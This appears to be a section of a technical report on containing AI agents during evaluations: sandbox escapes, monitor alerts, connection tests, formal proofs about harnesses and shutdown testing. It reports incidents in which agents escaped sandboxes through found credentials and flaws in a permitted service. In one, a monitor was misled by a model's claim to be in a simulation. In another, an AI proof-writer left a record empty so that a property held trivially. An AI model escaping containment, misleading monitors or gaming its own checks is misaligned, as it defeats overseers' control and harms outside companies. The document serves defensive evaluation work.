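A tester would need to run the script from the model's starting point and from every machine the model could take over, using every credential it could find there. The container in the Opus 4.7 exercise had a direct connection, so the simplest test would have found it. But Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it discovered during its exercise, so a test run only from its starting point might have passed.

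Testers would also have to repeat this for each environment. In August Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. It also asked them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox with no internet access. These requests are sensible, but they leave the checking to whoever runs the evaluation. In July, a signed assurance from either Anthropic or Irregular would have been sincere but wrong, and an outsider would have had to try the connection to discover the error.

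Such a test would not have prevented the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The testers intended the connection to be open, and the script would have confirmed that it was. Preventing the incident would have required a narrower boundary, such as one that allowed only a short list of addresses, or a monitor that could halt the run.

There is a strong case that no plausible test would have caught OpenAI's failure. The company says that it had tested and validated the sandbox. An ordinary connection test would have passed, because the sandbox did block direct connections. When an agent tried one on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused it. The escape went through a service that the sandbox was supposed to reach, and used flaws that the service's maker did not know about. Even a test of that service could have wrongly suggested that it was secure. On 6 July, after the rebuild, three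 attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later.

The scale of the search also supports this view. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them far more room to reason than its products allow, and set them some tasks that may have had no solution. A tester with a few weeks and a modest budget would struggle to match that effort, so a test that found nothing would not have shown that there was nothing to find.

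But a prior assessment can include a review of the design as well as attempts to break in. An outsider who read the network design could have seen that the sandbox's isolation depended on a single service with its own internet connection, and that many workloads shared one credential for it. Even without knowing of a particular flaw, they could have seen that any serious flaw in that service would open the boundary. Asking the plant engineer's question, whether one fault could disable several protections, might have led OpenAI to cut the service's internet connection and load the packages in advance.

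A supervised escape attempt with the same models, inside a second sandbox, might also have revealed the new route. Agents found it within about a day of the evaluations resuming, which suggests it was not especially hard for them to find.

A connection test would have missed OpenAI's flaw, but the company's own records would have given an independent assessor the best chance of stopping the run. By 7 July, staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and misuse the service in June, and responders had just repaired an administrator-level compromise. The leaders handling the July repair did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Together, these facts were good grounds to stop the run, and an assessor with a right to see earlier incidents might have connected them and refused to certify the environment.

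### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to dangerous behaviour. For models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, monitors now read the written reasoning during training and evaluations that use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

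This figure limits how long people may take to decide, not how long the system takes to stop. The period runs from when responders receive the page, before anyone has given a stop command, to when they are supposed to pause the activity. Staff are expected to meet this limit, but OpenAI has not published measurements of how often they do.

OpenAI's technical report also gives a goal of sending a notification within 30 minutes after a monitor has flagged the activity. If both 30-minute periods ran in full, one after the other, an hour would pass between detection and the decision to pause. That would still be much shorter than the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop on 19 July. Neither period includes the time before a monitor detects the activity, which was the longest part of the delay in July.

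OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. Some of Anthropic's new monitors, which read transcripts after a run, would have caught the other incidents the company tested but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring.

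The advice of 27 June suggests a different weakness, in how staff decide whether to stop a run. Responders had investigated the run and could have asked for it to end, but on-call staff judged that unnecessary, so a faster switch would have made no difference that day. OpenAI says it is now defining which behaviour requires escalation, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

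An outside party could measure much of this before the next large evaluation by holding a drill. The tester would start a harmless run that imitates a severe breach, at an hour the responders do not expect, and record when the monitor raises the alert, when someone answers the page, when that person orders a pause and when the last process ends. The time from the order to the end of the last process is the stop time. The earlier intervals would show whether anyone is likely to order a pause in time to prevent harm.

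## Checking a containment boundary by test and by proof

A drill like that measures how quickly people stop an agent that has already broken out. To find out whether an agent can break out at all, an outside party has to examine the containment boundary. It can try connections that the boundary should block, as in Lu's *Safe AI Evaluation*. It can also try to prove mathematically that the harness never carries out a forbidden action, as Moon and Varshney (2026) did in *Containment Verification* for one small harness.

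### One boundary inside another

Testers can only learn whether an agent will escape from its sandbox by giving it the chance, so Lu proposes nested containment, which puts the sandbox inside a separately enforced outer boundary. The monitor, the controls and the store of evidence go between the two boundaries. Testers can also put an imitation of an outside company's system there to see what the agent does when it finds one. If the agent crosses the inner boundary, the run can continue while the testers watch. The run must stop if the agent threatens the outer boundary or reaches an agreed limit, or if the monitoring fails.

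An outer boundary adds little protection if a single fault can breach both it and the inner boundary. At OpenAI, a second boundary that also let the package service through would have failed in the same way as the first.

Simple controls can constrain a very capable model because they do not depend on understanding it. A network rule can block internet access without using any information about the agent's plan. Checking a specific safety condition can be easier than doing the agent's task, which Lu calls the solve–verify asymmetry. The asymmetry does not hold for every safety property, but it lets an outside tester with modest resources check a network rule.

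### Trying connections

Lu's independent verifier judges a network rule by looking for a harmless test connection in a separately collected trace, but Lu leaves the procedure open. For the migration agent, an outside party could proceed as follows:

1. **Record the configuration.** The tester takes hashes of the network rules, the harness and the machine images, and notes the model version and every credential the agent holds.
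2. **List the permitted routes.** The agent needs the old database, the new database and the cloud provider's control service. The list gives the starting machine, destination and credential for each, and every other route is forbidden.
3. **Install the instruments.** A sensor on the sandbox's side of the network rule records attempts. A server on the public internet, which the tester controls, records any forbidden connection that arrives.
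4. **Try allowed and forbidden connections.** Each one carries a random label and no real data, so the tester can identify it in the records and a breach harms nobody. The agent's cloud credential lets it start new servers, so the tester also starts one and repeats the attempts from there.
5. **Compare the records.** The verifier matches the list of attempts against the sensor's trace and the logs at each destination.
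6. **Sign and store the result.** A digital signature shows who issued the record and becomes invalid if anyone changes it. The tester then lodges the record outside the developer's control.

The allowed connections matter because a dead sensor also reports no traffic. So does a working sensor if the network cable is unplugged or the test script never ran. A tester who tries only forbidden connections could mistake any of these faults for a secure boundary. The combinations of results have different meanings:

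| Connection | Sensor | Destination | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Attempt recorded | Arrival recorded | The route and the instruments work |
| Allowed | Nothing | Arrival recorded | The sensor is faulty |
| Allowed | Nothing | Nothing | The script, the network or the instruments may be down, so the test is void |
| Forbidden | Attempt recorded | Nothing | The boundary blocked this connection |
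| Forbidden | Nothing | Nothing | There is no evidence that the attempt took place |
| Forbidden | Either | Arrival recorded | The boundary failed |

The tester also needs to contact the internet server from an ordinary machine outside the sandbox, to confirm that the server would have recorded a connection that reached it. The allowed connections used to check the sensor must resemble the forbidden ones. A sensor that records only the older type of internet address (IPv4) would pass a check that used an allowed IPv4 connection to a database, but would miss a forbidden connection over the newer type (IPv6).

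A test result covers only the connections tried. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,536 ports, which makes about 280 trillion possible destinations. Trying them all from one machine would take about nine years at a million attempts a second. Testers therefore have to choose samples, and reading the network rules helps them choose well. Sampling works well for checking a rule that blocks everything except a short list, but it is much worse at finding a flaw that only one particular sequence of messages can trigger, like those in OpenAI's package service.

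Lu proposes that the verifier repeat the check whenever a change to the environment could affect the control. This could become expensive, so Lu suggests that teams sharing test infrastructure reuse earlier findings and check only what differs. Researchers do not yet know how to tell when an earlier finding is still valid.

### Proving a rule for every action

In deductive verification, someone states a property in a logical language, and software checks a proof that a program has that property for every possible input. This method is poorly suited to an AI model because nobody can state in logic what the model will output. Moon and Varshney instead prove a property of the harness.

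Their proof assumes the model can emit any action. Programmers who use verification tools call this "havoc" semantics. The model appears in the proof as a procedure with no body that can return any value of a fixed type. That type covers every action the harness accepts, such as reading a file, with every possible argument, such as the file's name. If the harness behaves safely for every such value, it behaves safely whatever the model's training or intentions.

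A small example shows how such a proof works. A harness accepts requests to write a file, and its policy is that the agent may write only inside a folder called /work. For each request, the harness works out which file the request refers to. It writes the file if that file is in /work and refuses otherwise. The proof has two steps:

- Before the first action, the agent has written nothing, so it has written nothing outside /work.
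- Assume that this is still true after n actions. The next request refers either to a file in /work, in which case the new file is inside the folder, or to a file elsewhere, in which case the harness writes nothing. So it is also true after n + 1 actions.

By induction, the agent never writes outside /work, however long it runs. The proof covers every possible file name, which a tester could never do, and it doesn't require trying any of them.

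A proof can succeed without securing the boundary if the property is poorly worded. In a file path, ".." means "go up one level", so /work/../payroll begins with /work but leads to a different folder. If the property were "every path written begins with /work" and the harness compared only the opening characters, the proof would succeed but the agent could still overwrite the payroll files. Moon and Varshney's rule for reading files also requires the path to start with the workspace folder, so its practical value depends on whether other code resolves such paths first.

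A real harness is too complicated for the two-step argument alone, so Moon and Varshney describe it twice. An abstract description contains just enough to state the policy, and a concrete one follows the harness's actual operation. Let s be the state before a step, a the model's action, e the resulting effect and s′ the state afterwards. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that each step must meet. They first prove that the abstract description meets its version of Π for every sequence of actions. They then prove that the concrete description "refines" the abstract one, which requires three things:

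- Both descriptions start in matching states.
- For every concrete step with action a, the abstract description has a step with the same action and a matching effect, and the two end in matching states.
- Whenever the abstract step meets the policy, so does the concrete step.

Therefore, for any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the concrete description satisfies Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) at every step i.

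### PocketFlow and the empty list

Moon and Varshney verified a version of PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal open-source harness that moves an agent through a graph of steps. This version accepts four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only under its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

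The proof consists of six modules in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Claude models wrote much of it in an automated process that drafted the specification, the harness description and the proof, and repaired the proof when Dafny rejected it. The process ran four times on two example agents and used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. Dafny then took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

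An AI that writes its own specification may write one that is trivially true. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the harness's code from the step that drafted the properties. They also made two damaged versions of each proof, one with its substance removed and one with a planted error, and required Dafny to reject both. They repeated the process with the code visible to measure the effect of hiding it.

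In one run with visible code, Dafny accepted a proof that passed all the checks but did not restrict which documents the agent could read. The example agent retrieved documents from an approved list, but the template for the properties had a place to record tool calls and none for document reads. The AI detected the mismatch and left the record of tool calls empty throughout, so the property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was true only because there were no recorded tool calls. When the code was hidden, the AI recorded document reads as tool calls, and the property did restrict them.

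An empty record in a proof is like a dead sensor in a network test. Moon and Varshney propose confirming, before accepting a proof, that each property concerns something that can actually happen, which is similar to trying an allowed connection in a network test. An outside assessor should ask for this check, because in this case the verifier ran successfully without revealing the problem.

### What each method leaves out

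Moon and Varshney's guarantee assumes effect exclusivity, their term for the condition that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. The proof does not cover an agent that runs Python code directly, uses a network connection left open, or exploits a flaw in the operating system.

| | Connection test | Proof about the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The real installation, on the day of the test | A mathematical description of the software |
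| Cases covered | The connections that the tester tried | Every action the interface accepts, in runs of any length |
| Network left open by mistake | Found, if the tester tries that route | Outside the proof |
| Unknown flaw in a permitted service | Found only if the tester triggers it | Outside the proof, unless it also covers the service |
| Harm through permitted actions | Not covered | Not covered, unless the policy forbids it |
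| Changes that require a new check | Network, credentials, machines, software | Code, policy, interface |

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude attacked real companies through the open connection, and a correct proof about the harness would not have ruled this out. A proof about OpenAI's harness would not have been enough either, because the harness permitted requests for software packages.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the verified interface, but a more capable model is more likely to find a route around it. They recommend a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from a bypass, but acknowledge that sandboxes have flaws too. Their example is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went undiscovered for almost a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

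A proof also guarantees less when the interface allows broader actions. Moon and Varshney note that if one of the permitted actions is to run any command, the proof limits the agent only to whatever that command can do. This is a serious limitation because many useful agents write and run their own code. The migration agent does so on a rented server. A proof could show that the harness starts the agent's script on that server and nowhere else, but the server's network rules determine what the script can then reach, and those rules need to be tested.

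The last gap is harm through permitted actions. If the migration agent may delete duplicate records, it can delete records that are not duplicates without breaking any rule about tools or folders. Richer policies can close part of this gap. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy for monitoring agents that takes account of earlier actions. It includes a proof in Lean, another proof language, that seven safety properties hold over action sequences of any length. One of its example queries checks whether the policy keeps secret data out of the text the agent reads. But someone has to think of each rule first, and "delete only true duplicates" is hard to state without defining a duplicate.

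Proofs can also cover skills, the instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. An operating-system sandbox allows or blocks each operation, but it cannot check whether the operator approved that operation for a particular skill. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes checking each skill against a declared list of capabilities and distributing the proof with the skill, so that whoever installs the skill can recheck the proof. Human reviewers would still decide whether the skill should exist.

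### Checking someone else's proof

A proof is useful to an outside party because it does not matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does no harm if an AI invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. A vendor could therefore write the proof for its own harness, and an assessor could check it without trusting the vendor's competence or honesty.

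Outsiders can check even enormous proofs. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a separate effort to prove the theorem in Lean, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

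The assessor of a harness would also start with a copy of the checker from a source other than the vendor. The assessor would then search for statements that the author told the checker to accept without proof, because a false assumption can make anything provable. Lean and Rocq, a similar system, leave the final check to a small core program called a kernel. Dafny relies on a much larger automatic solver, so Moon and Varshney include Dafny's verifier and compiler among the things a user must trust.

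Then the assessor has to read the specification, because a proof checker can't establish whether it is the right one. A vendor and its customer may well disagree about what "contained" means. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. In the empty-list case, a careful reader might have caught an error that the software accepted.

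### Matching the proved code to the running code

A valid proof about the right property is still of little use if the company runs different code. Moon and Varshney's proof covers a version of PocketFlow written in Dafny, which the Dafny compiler translates into Python. It does not cover the ordinary PocketFlow package that a company might install. Even for the translated version, the theorem is about the mathematical description, and Moon and Varshney exclude timing, hardware faults and several tasks running at once. When they tested the translated program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

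Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from outside AI. The company is verifying parts of the software behind the Monad blockchain. Its main case shows what verification can miss when the implementation differs from the model that was proved correct. In a second case, a proof about the code itself exposed a defect that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

Bugs can also be in code that the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. A researcher then tested it with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs outside the proofs. The researcher's own account,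 *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me), traces them to an unverified archive reader and to the Lean runtime, the supporting software every Lean program relies on. This is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, and it suggests that assessors should focus tests on the parts the proof leaves out.

One way to narrow the gap is to prove properties of the compiled program, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that this removes the need to trust the compiler. It also makes matching much simpler, because the assessor checks that the program in the proof and the program on the company's server have identical hashes. A fixation could then include the hash of the program, the specification, the version of the checker and its result. If the program runs on a vendor's computers,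 the assessor also needs evidence of which file those computers loaded.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the labor required would alone have ruled out proof for most harnesses. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

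In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

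The project began with existing fuzz tests, which had run each library on many inputs. Claude turned the expected outcome of each test into a general statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. It then wrote a proof, which Rocq's kernel checked. The same approach might work for a containment boundary. A test that checks whether one forbidden request fails could become a statement that every request outside the permitted list fails.

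The comparison with seL4 exaggerates how much the effort has fallen. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than proving that a program doesn't crash. Anthropic and Theorem also had existing tests to work from. Even so, a few weeks for 123 libraries is a large change, and it makes proofs about a harness practical for many more developers.

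These proofs have limits that would matter for agents. They cover programs that do one thing at a time, whereas a harness often runs several agents and tools at once. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, adds that they leave out libraries loaded while the program runs and abnormal hardware behaviour. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 design that Leip's team works on. Where Claude had to fix bugs before completing a proof, the proof covers the repaired library and not the copies already in use.

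Anthropic has published proofs for programs that needed no changes and invited outsiders to check them. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check this description, Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases. An assessor could check a harness similarly by running the same actions through the real system and the description in the proof and looking for differences.

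People still have to read the descriptions that a proof relies on. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of the Signal messaging app's encryption library. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines describing the required properties and the processor's behaviour. A reviewer can leave the proof to the checker but has to read the descriptions, because an error in them could make the result meaningless. For a harness, the amount to read would grow with the number of actions it accepts. Moon and Varshney want to try LangChain next, a much larger framework than PocketFlow, and they don't yet know whether their method will work with dozens of kinds of action.

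## Stopping an agent and everything it has started: a worked test

An agent inside a containment boundary can still start work that continues after the agent stops. To stop that work too, Lu proposes coordinated shutdown, in which the test environment records everything each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agents cannot alter this record. When the run has to stop, a shutdown controller reads the record, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.

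The order of these steps can matter. If a program is set to start a task when the agent stops communicating, the controller has to disable that task before it ends the agent. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so the safest order may not be the fastest way to stop it. The controller also has to deal with saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings, because these can affect other agents and programs after the run ends.

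Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a risk-management profile from UC Berkeley for treating shutdown as if it involved only one entity. Once an agent has delegated tasks and handed out keys, "Killing the parent does not recall the children". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervisor, and recommends passing the interruption down to them.

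There is little evidence on how many released agents can stop everything they have started. The emergency-stop item in AgentStripes requires that halting ends the ongoing work. Of the 30 agents that Naik and colleagues assessed, 13 scored adequate or better on this item, 10 scored lower, and 7 had no rating because too few of the language models acting as judges could decide from the files they saw. On the weaker requirement that someone outside can pause or stop a run, 24 agents scored adequate or better. Nobody tested the stop controls by using them, so the 13 agents only appear to have a working emergency stop.

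### One stop, several stop times

The following example is constructed, and all its figures are invented. A company is testing a purchasing agent that compares suppliers' prices and places orders. The agent has started three sub-agents, scheduled a job for later and obtained a cloud credential. A tester presses Stop and watches what happens:

| Time after the command | Event | End point reached |
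|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The main process ends | The main program has stopped |
| 5 seconds | Two sub-agents end | Three of the four agents have stopped |
| 4 minutes | The third sub-agent ends | All the agents have stopped |
| 30 minutes | The scheduled job starts, places one order and ends within a second | All the work the agent started has ended |
| 60 minutes | The cloud credential expires | The agent's access has ended |

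Each of these times is a correct measure of how long the agent took to stop, but the longest is 1,800 times the shortest. A figure of two seconds leaves out the order placed at 30 minutes, which the company has to pay for. The record therefore has to state the end point next to the figure, for example "from the press of the button to the end of the last process that the agent started". It should also state the starting point, because a busy system may take a while to pass the command on.

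The later times may have nothing to do with the Stop button. The credential expired because it was valid for only an hour. If it had been valid for a year, the same stop mechanism would have left it usable for a year. The command may have stopped the third sub-agent slowly, or it may have had no effect and the sub-agent finished its task. To find out, the tester can give the sub-agent a 40-minute task and see whether it still stops after four minutes.

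If the scheduled job repeats every day, the work has no end, and the tester should record that instead of a time. The credential's expiry is a reliable end point only if nobody renews it and nothing uses it in its last minute to start a new server. The length of the test also matters, because a tester who stopped watching after ten minutes would report a stop time of four minutes and never learn of the order.

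*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail criterion that nothing more from a run may take effect once the caller sees that the run has stopped. An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. If the purchasing agent's screen shows "Stopped" after two seconds, the order at 30 minutes is a failure. But a mechanism could pass by waiting an hour before showing "Stopped", so a tester needs to report the stop time along with the pass or fail.

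Khan applied this rule to six frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Small test programs without an AI model started a slow tool, cancelled the run and checked whether the tool's action still took effect. In all six frameworks, the action could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

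In three of the Python frameworks, cancellation worked when the tool was of a type that Python can interrupt. Whether a stop works can therefore depend on how someone wrote a single tool, which an operator cannot see. Khan's programs show that the failure is possible but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. Each program involved only one action already under way.

The moment the company withdraws the agent's authority may also have legal consequences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording separate times for the legal revocation and the technical end of activity, and measuring the interval between them. For the purchasing agent, the revocation could come at minute zero and the technical end at minute 60, and the disputed order would fall between the two.

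### The test, step by step

An outside party could test the purchasing agent using copied data and imitations of the suppliers' websites. The test would have six steps: an inventory, the trigger, observation from outside, a search for residual activity, a restart and a signed record.

The inventory lists everything that could carry the agent's work or authority on after the agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls these things carriers, and its list includes child processes, delegated credentials, open sessions, queued messages, timers, scheduled jobs, reservations, records of failed actions waiting to be retried, and webhooks (web addresses that start an action when another service calls them). The tester then gives the agent tasks that lead it to create at least one carrier of each kind, and labels each one for tracing. Comparing the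 inventory with the shutdown controller's own record may reveal a fault before anyone triggers the shutdown, because the controller is unlikely to cancel a job that is missing from its record. In July, OpenAI's responders similarly evidently lacked a complete list of what was running.

Some carriers may be shared. If a sub-agent also works for the sales department, ending it would stop legitimate work. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only under the sales department's permission, with the purchasing agent's permission removed. The tester should therefore note in advance which activity should continue.

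Before the trigger, the tester writes down the end points, what counts as a failure and how long the observation will last, so that nobody can choose a convenient end point after seeing the result. The person who would press the button in an emergency then presses the real button at a moment the tester picks. A clock outside the tested system records the time, and the tester checks that the other machines' clocks agree with it. The command must reach the harness or the machines directly, because asking the model to stop would instead test whether it complies with shutdown, as *ShutdownMod* does.

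The tester has to watch from outside because the system's own report can be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three coding agents stop background tasks. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the task properly. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Each result was the same in five runs. The researchers could detect the surviving process because they judged every result by the state of the agent's container, not by what the agent's tools reported.

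Reports that an agent has been stopped can all be true and still mislead. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But the agent has already queued a message and reserved something with an outside provider, so another program can read the message and complete the transaction. For the purchasing agent, the tester would need to see the imitation supplier websites, where an order would arrive, as well as the company's own machines.

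In the search for residual activity, the tester goes through the inventory item by item. This includes listing the machines still running, reading the queues and schedules, checking network traffic for the labels, and trying the old credential on a harmless request to see whether it still works. The tester has to check more than once, because a message can be in transit between two systems while both appear empty. For the purchasing agent, the search has to last more than an hour to cover both the scheduled job and the credential's full life.

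A stop is more secure if the service that receives the agent's requests also refuses them. Zhu and Wang tested this with a small set of simulated cases. An action that the agent had already scheduled still took effect when someone only cancelled the task. It also took effect when the issuer of permissions had withdrawn the agent's authority but the receiving service had not yet begun to check for the withdrawal. When the service did check, it rejected the action, even after a restart.

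The verdict needs three possible values, which Zhu and Wang call quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate. If the log of the suppliers' websites has a ten-minute gap, the tester does not know whether an order arrived during that time, so the verdict is indeterminate. Later confirmation that everything has stopped should not change a failure into a pass, because the late order has already gone out.

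Next, the tester restarts the system, because someone will eventually want to use it again and saved work may then resume. Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task survived when they resumed a Claude Code session, although it did not run in the non-interactive mode they tested. Khan found that, in both versions of LangGraph, resuming after a pause for approval repeated an action the agent had completed before the pause. A purchasing agent with this fault could place the same order twice.

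*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists saved state that a recovery should cover: memories and summaries of them, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans and files shared with other agents. It recommends isolating this material and recording where it came from before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy evidence of what happened. The tester should also check whether the agent's identity still exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity that is revoked but not removed can keep its registration and trusted connections to other systems.

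Finally, the tester signs and files the record, as after a connection test. The record includes the configuration, the inventory, the time of every event, the chosen end points, the length of the observation and the verdict for each trial. It must include the failed and indeterminate trials, because any failure rate calculated without them would be meaningless.

### Conditions to vary

A stop that works on a quiet afternoon may fail in an emergency. The tester should repeat the test under at least eight conditions:

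| Condition | How the tester creates it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Press Stop while the agent waits for work | Little, which makes this the easiest case |
| Mid-action | Press Stop while a tool is running | The action takes effect after the screen shows "Stopped" |
| Full load | Keep every sub-agent and queue busy | The command waits behind other work |
| Lost network | Cut the controller off from some machines | Those machines carry on with old permissions |
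| Failed control server | Switch off the server that sends the command | The button does nothing |
| Operator absent | Leave an alert unanswered | Nobody gives the command |
| Many agents at once | Stop hundreds of agents together | The controller misses some, or a scheduler starts replacements |
| Action that cannot be undone | Press Stop just before, during and just after a simulated payment | The payment goes through but the agent has no record of it |

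Testing the stop while the agent is mid-action often shows how the stop works. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) gives sample code in which the agent checks an external switch before each step. This design is sensible because the switch is outside the agent's process. But the agent doesn't check the switch during a step, so if a step takes four minutes, the stop can take that long too.

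When a network connection is lost, some parts of a system can stop while others continue. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, created this situation on 16 rented servers. Eight were gateways, which check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. An order to revoke the permission went to two relay servers, each responsible for four gateways. Both relays confirmed receiving and storing the order, but a network rule prevented the second from reaching its gateways.

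The researchers then sent 225 requests. The 112 that went through the second relay's gateways all took effect, and the other gateways blocked the rest. This split was predictable because the researchers had assigned each request to a gateway in advance. The more useful finding is that the confirmations looked the same whether or not the stop worked. Anyone relying on them would have concluded that the agent had lost its access, even though about half of its requests were still succeeding.

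The tester makes the control server fail to find out what the agent does when it receives no instruction. In Hemingway's sample code, the agent keeps running if the switch has no setting at all, so deleting the setting would disable the stop, although the post recommends designs that halt in such a case. One way to do this is to issue credentials that expire after a few minutes unless the controller renews them. Zhu and Wang note that this limits how long an agent's authority can outlast its controller. However, a brief fault in the controller would also halt agents that were doing nothing wrong.

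If no operator is present, a time limit may have to end the run, but Khan found that time limits can also fail. In LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, actions could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished. OpenAI's framework handled this most carefully of the six, because it does not allow its own time limit to be set on a type of tool that it cannot interrupt.

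In an emergency, several of these conditions are likely to occur together. An agent that has started hundreds of copies of itself will probably also overload the network and the control server. Eight conditions make 28 pairs, so a tester with limited time should choose the combinations that seem most likely in a real failure.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the stop works in every trial. The tester still cannot conclude that it never fails, but can put an upper limit on how often it does. Let p be the probability that the stop fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability equal to 5 per cent:

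p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the tester would have had less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no failures. The last column below assumes that each trial takes an hour and that the tester runs one at a time:

| Trials without a failure | What they support | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Failure rate below about 45% | 5 hours |
| 59 | Failure rate below 5% | 2.5 days |
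| 299 | Failure rate below 1% | 12.5 days |
| 2,995 | Failure rate below 0.1% | 125 days |

Five repetitions is a common choice in this field. Naik and colleagues require at least five runs of each scenario before accepting them as evidence of an agent's main safety behaviours, and Li and colleagues used five in their runs with a real model. A stop that fails in four emergencies out of ten could still succeed five times in a row. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and report only that no exception occurred in five runs.

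The tester must choose the number of trials in advance and count every failure. To support "below 5%", the tester needs 59 trials if none fail and 93 if one fails. Adding trials after a failure until the figure looks acceptable invalidates the bound. The developer should also look for the fault behind any failure and repair it. The repair changes the configuration, so the count starts again from zero.

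Spreading the trials over different conditions weakens the result for each one. If 59 trials are divided among the eight conditions, each condition gets about seven, which is only enough to show a failure rate below 35 per cent. Running 59 under every condition takes 472 trials, or about 20 days. Testers can shorten this by running several copies at once, if the copies do not share a queue, a control server or anything else that could make them fail together.

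The formula holds only if the trials are independent, and trials of software often aren't. If a harness loses track of scheduled jobs only when two agents have created them, 59 trials with one agent will all succeed and the fault will go undetected. Liu and colleagues ran their lost-network experiment 30 times on each of two sets of servers and got exactly 112 unauthorised actions every time. They don't treat the runs as 60 independent samples, because the layout of the network determined the result.

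Varying the structure of a test can be more informative than repeating it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate, where the run pauses until a person gives permission. All 577 actions due in the same step as the gate took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 due later did. The 577 identical results amount to one fact about the software, but random variation was needed to show exactly which actions the pause failed to stop.

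If an agent keeps notes between trials, the first stop may change how it behaves before the second. The tester can prevent this by restoring the agent, its memory and its surroundings from a clean copy before each trial. This does not help if a vendor hosts the model and updates it partway through the series.

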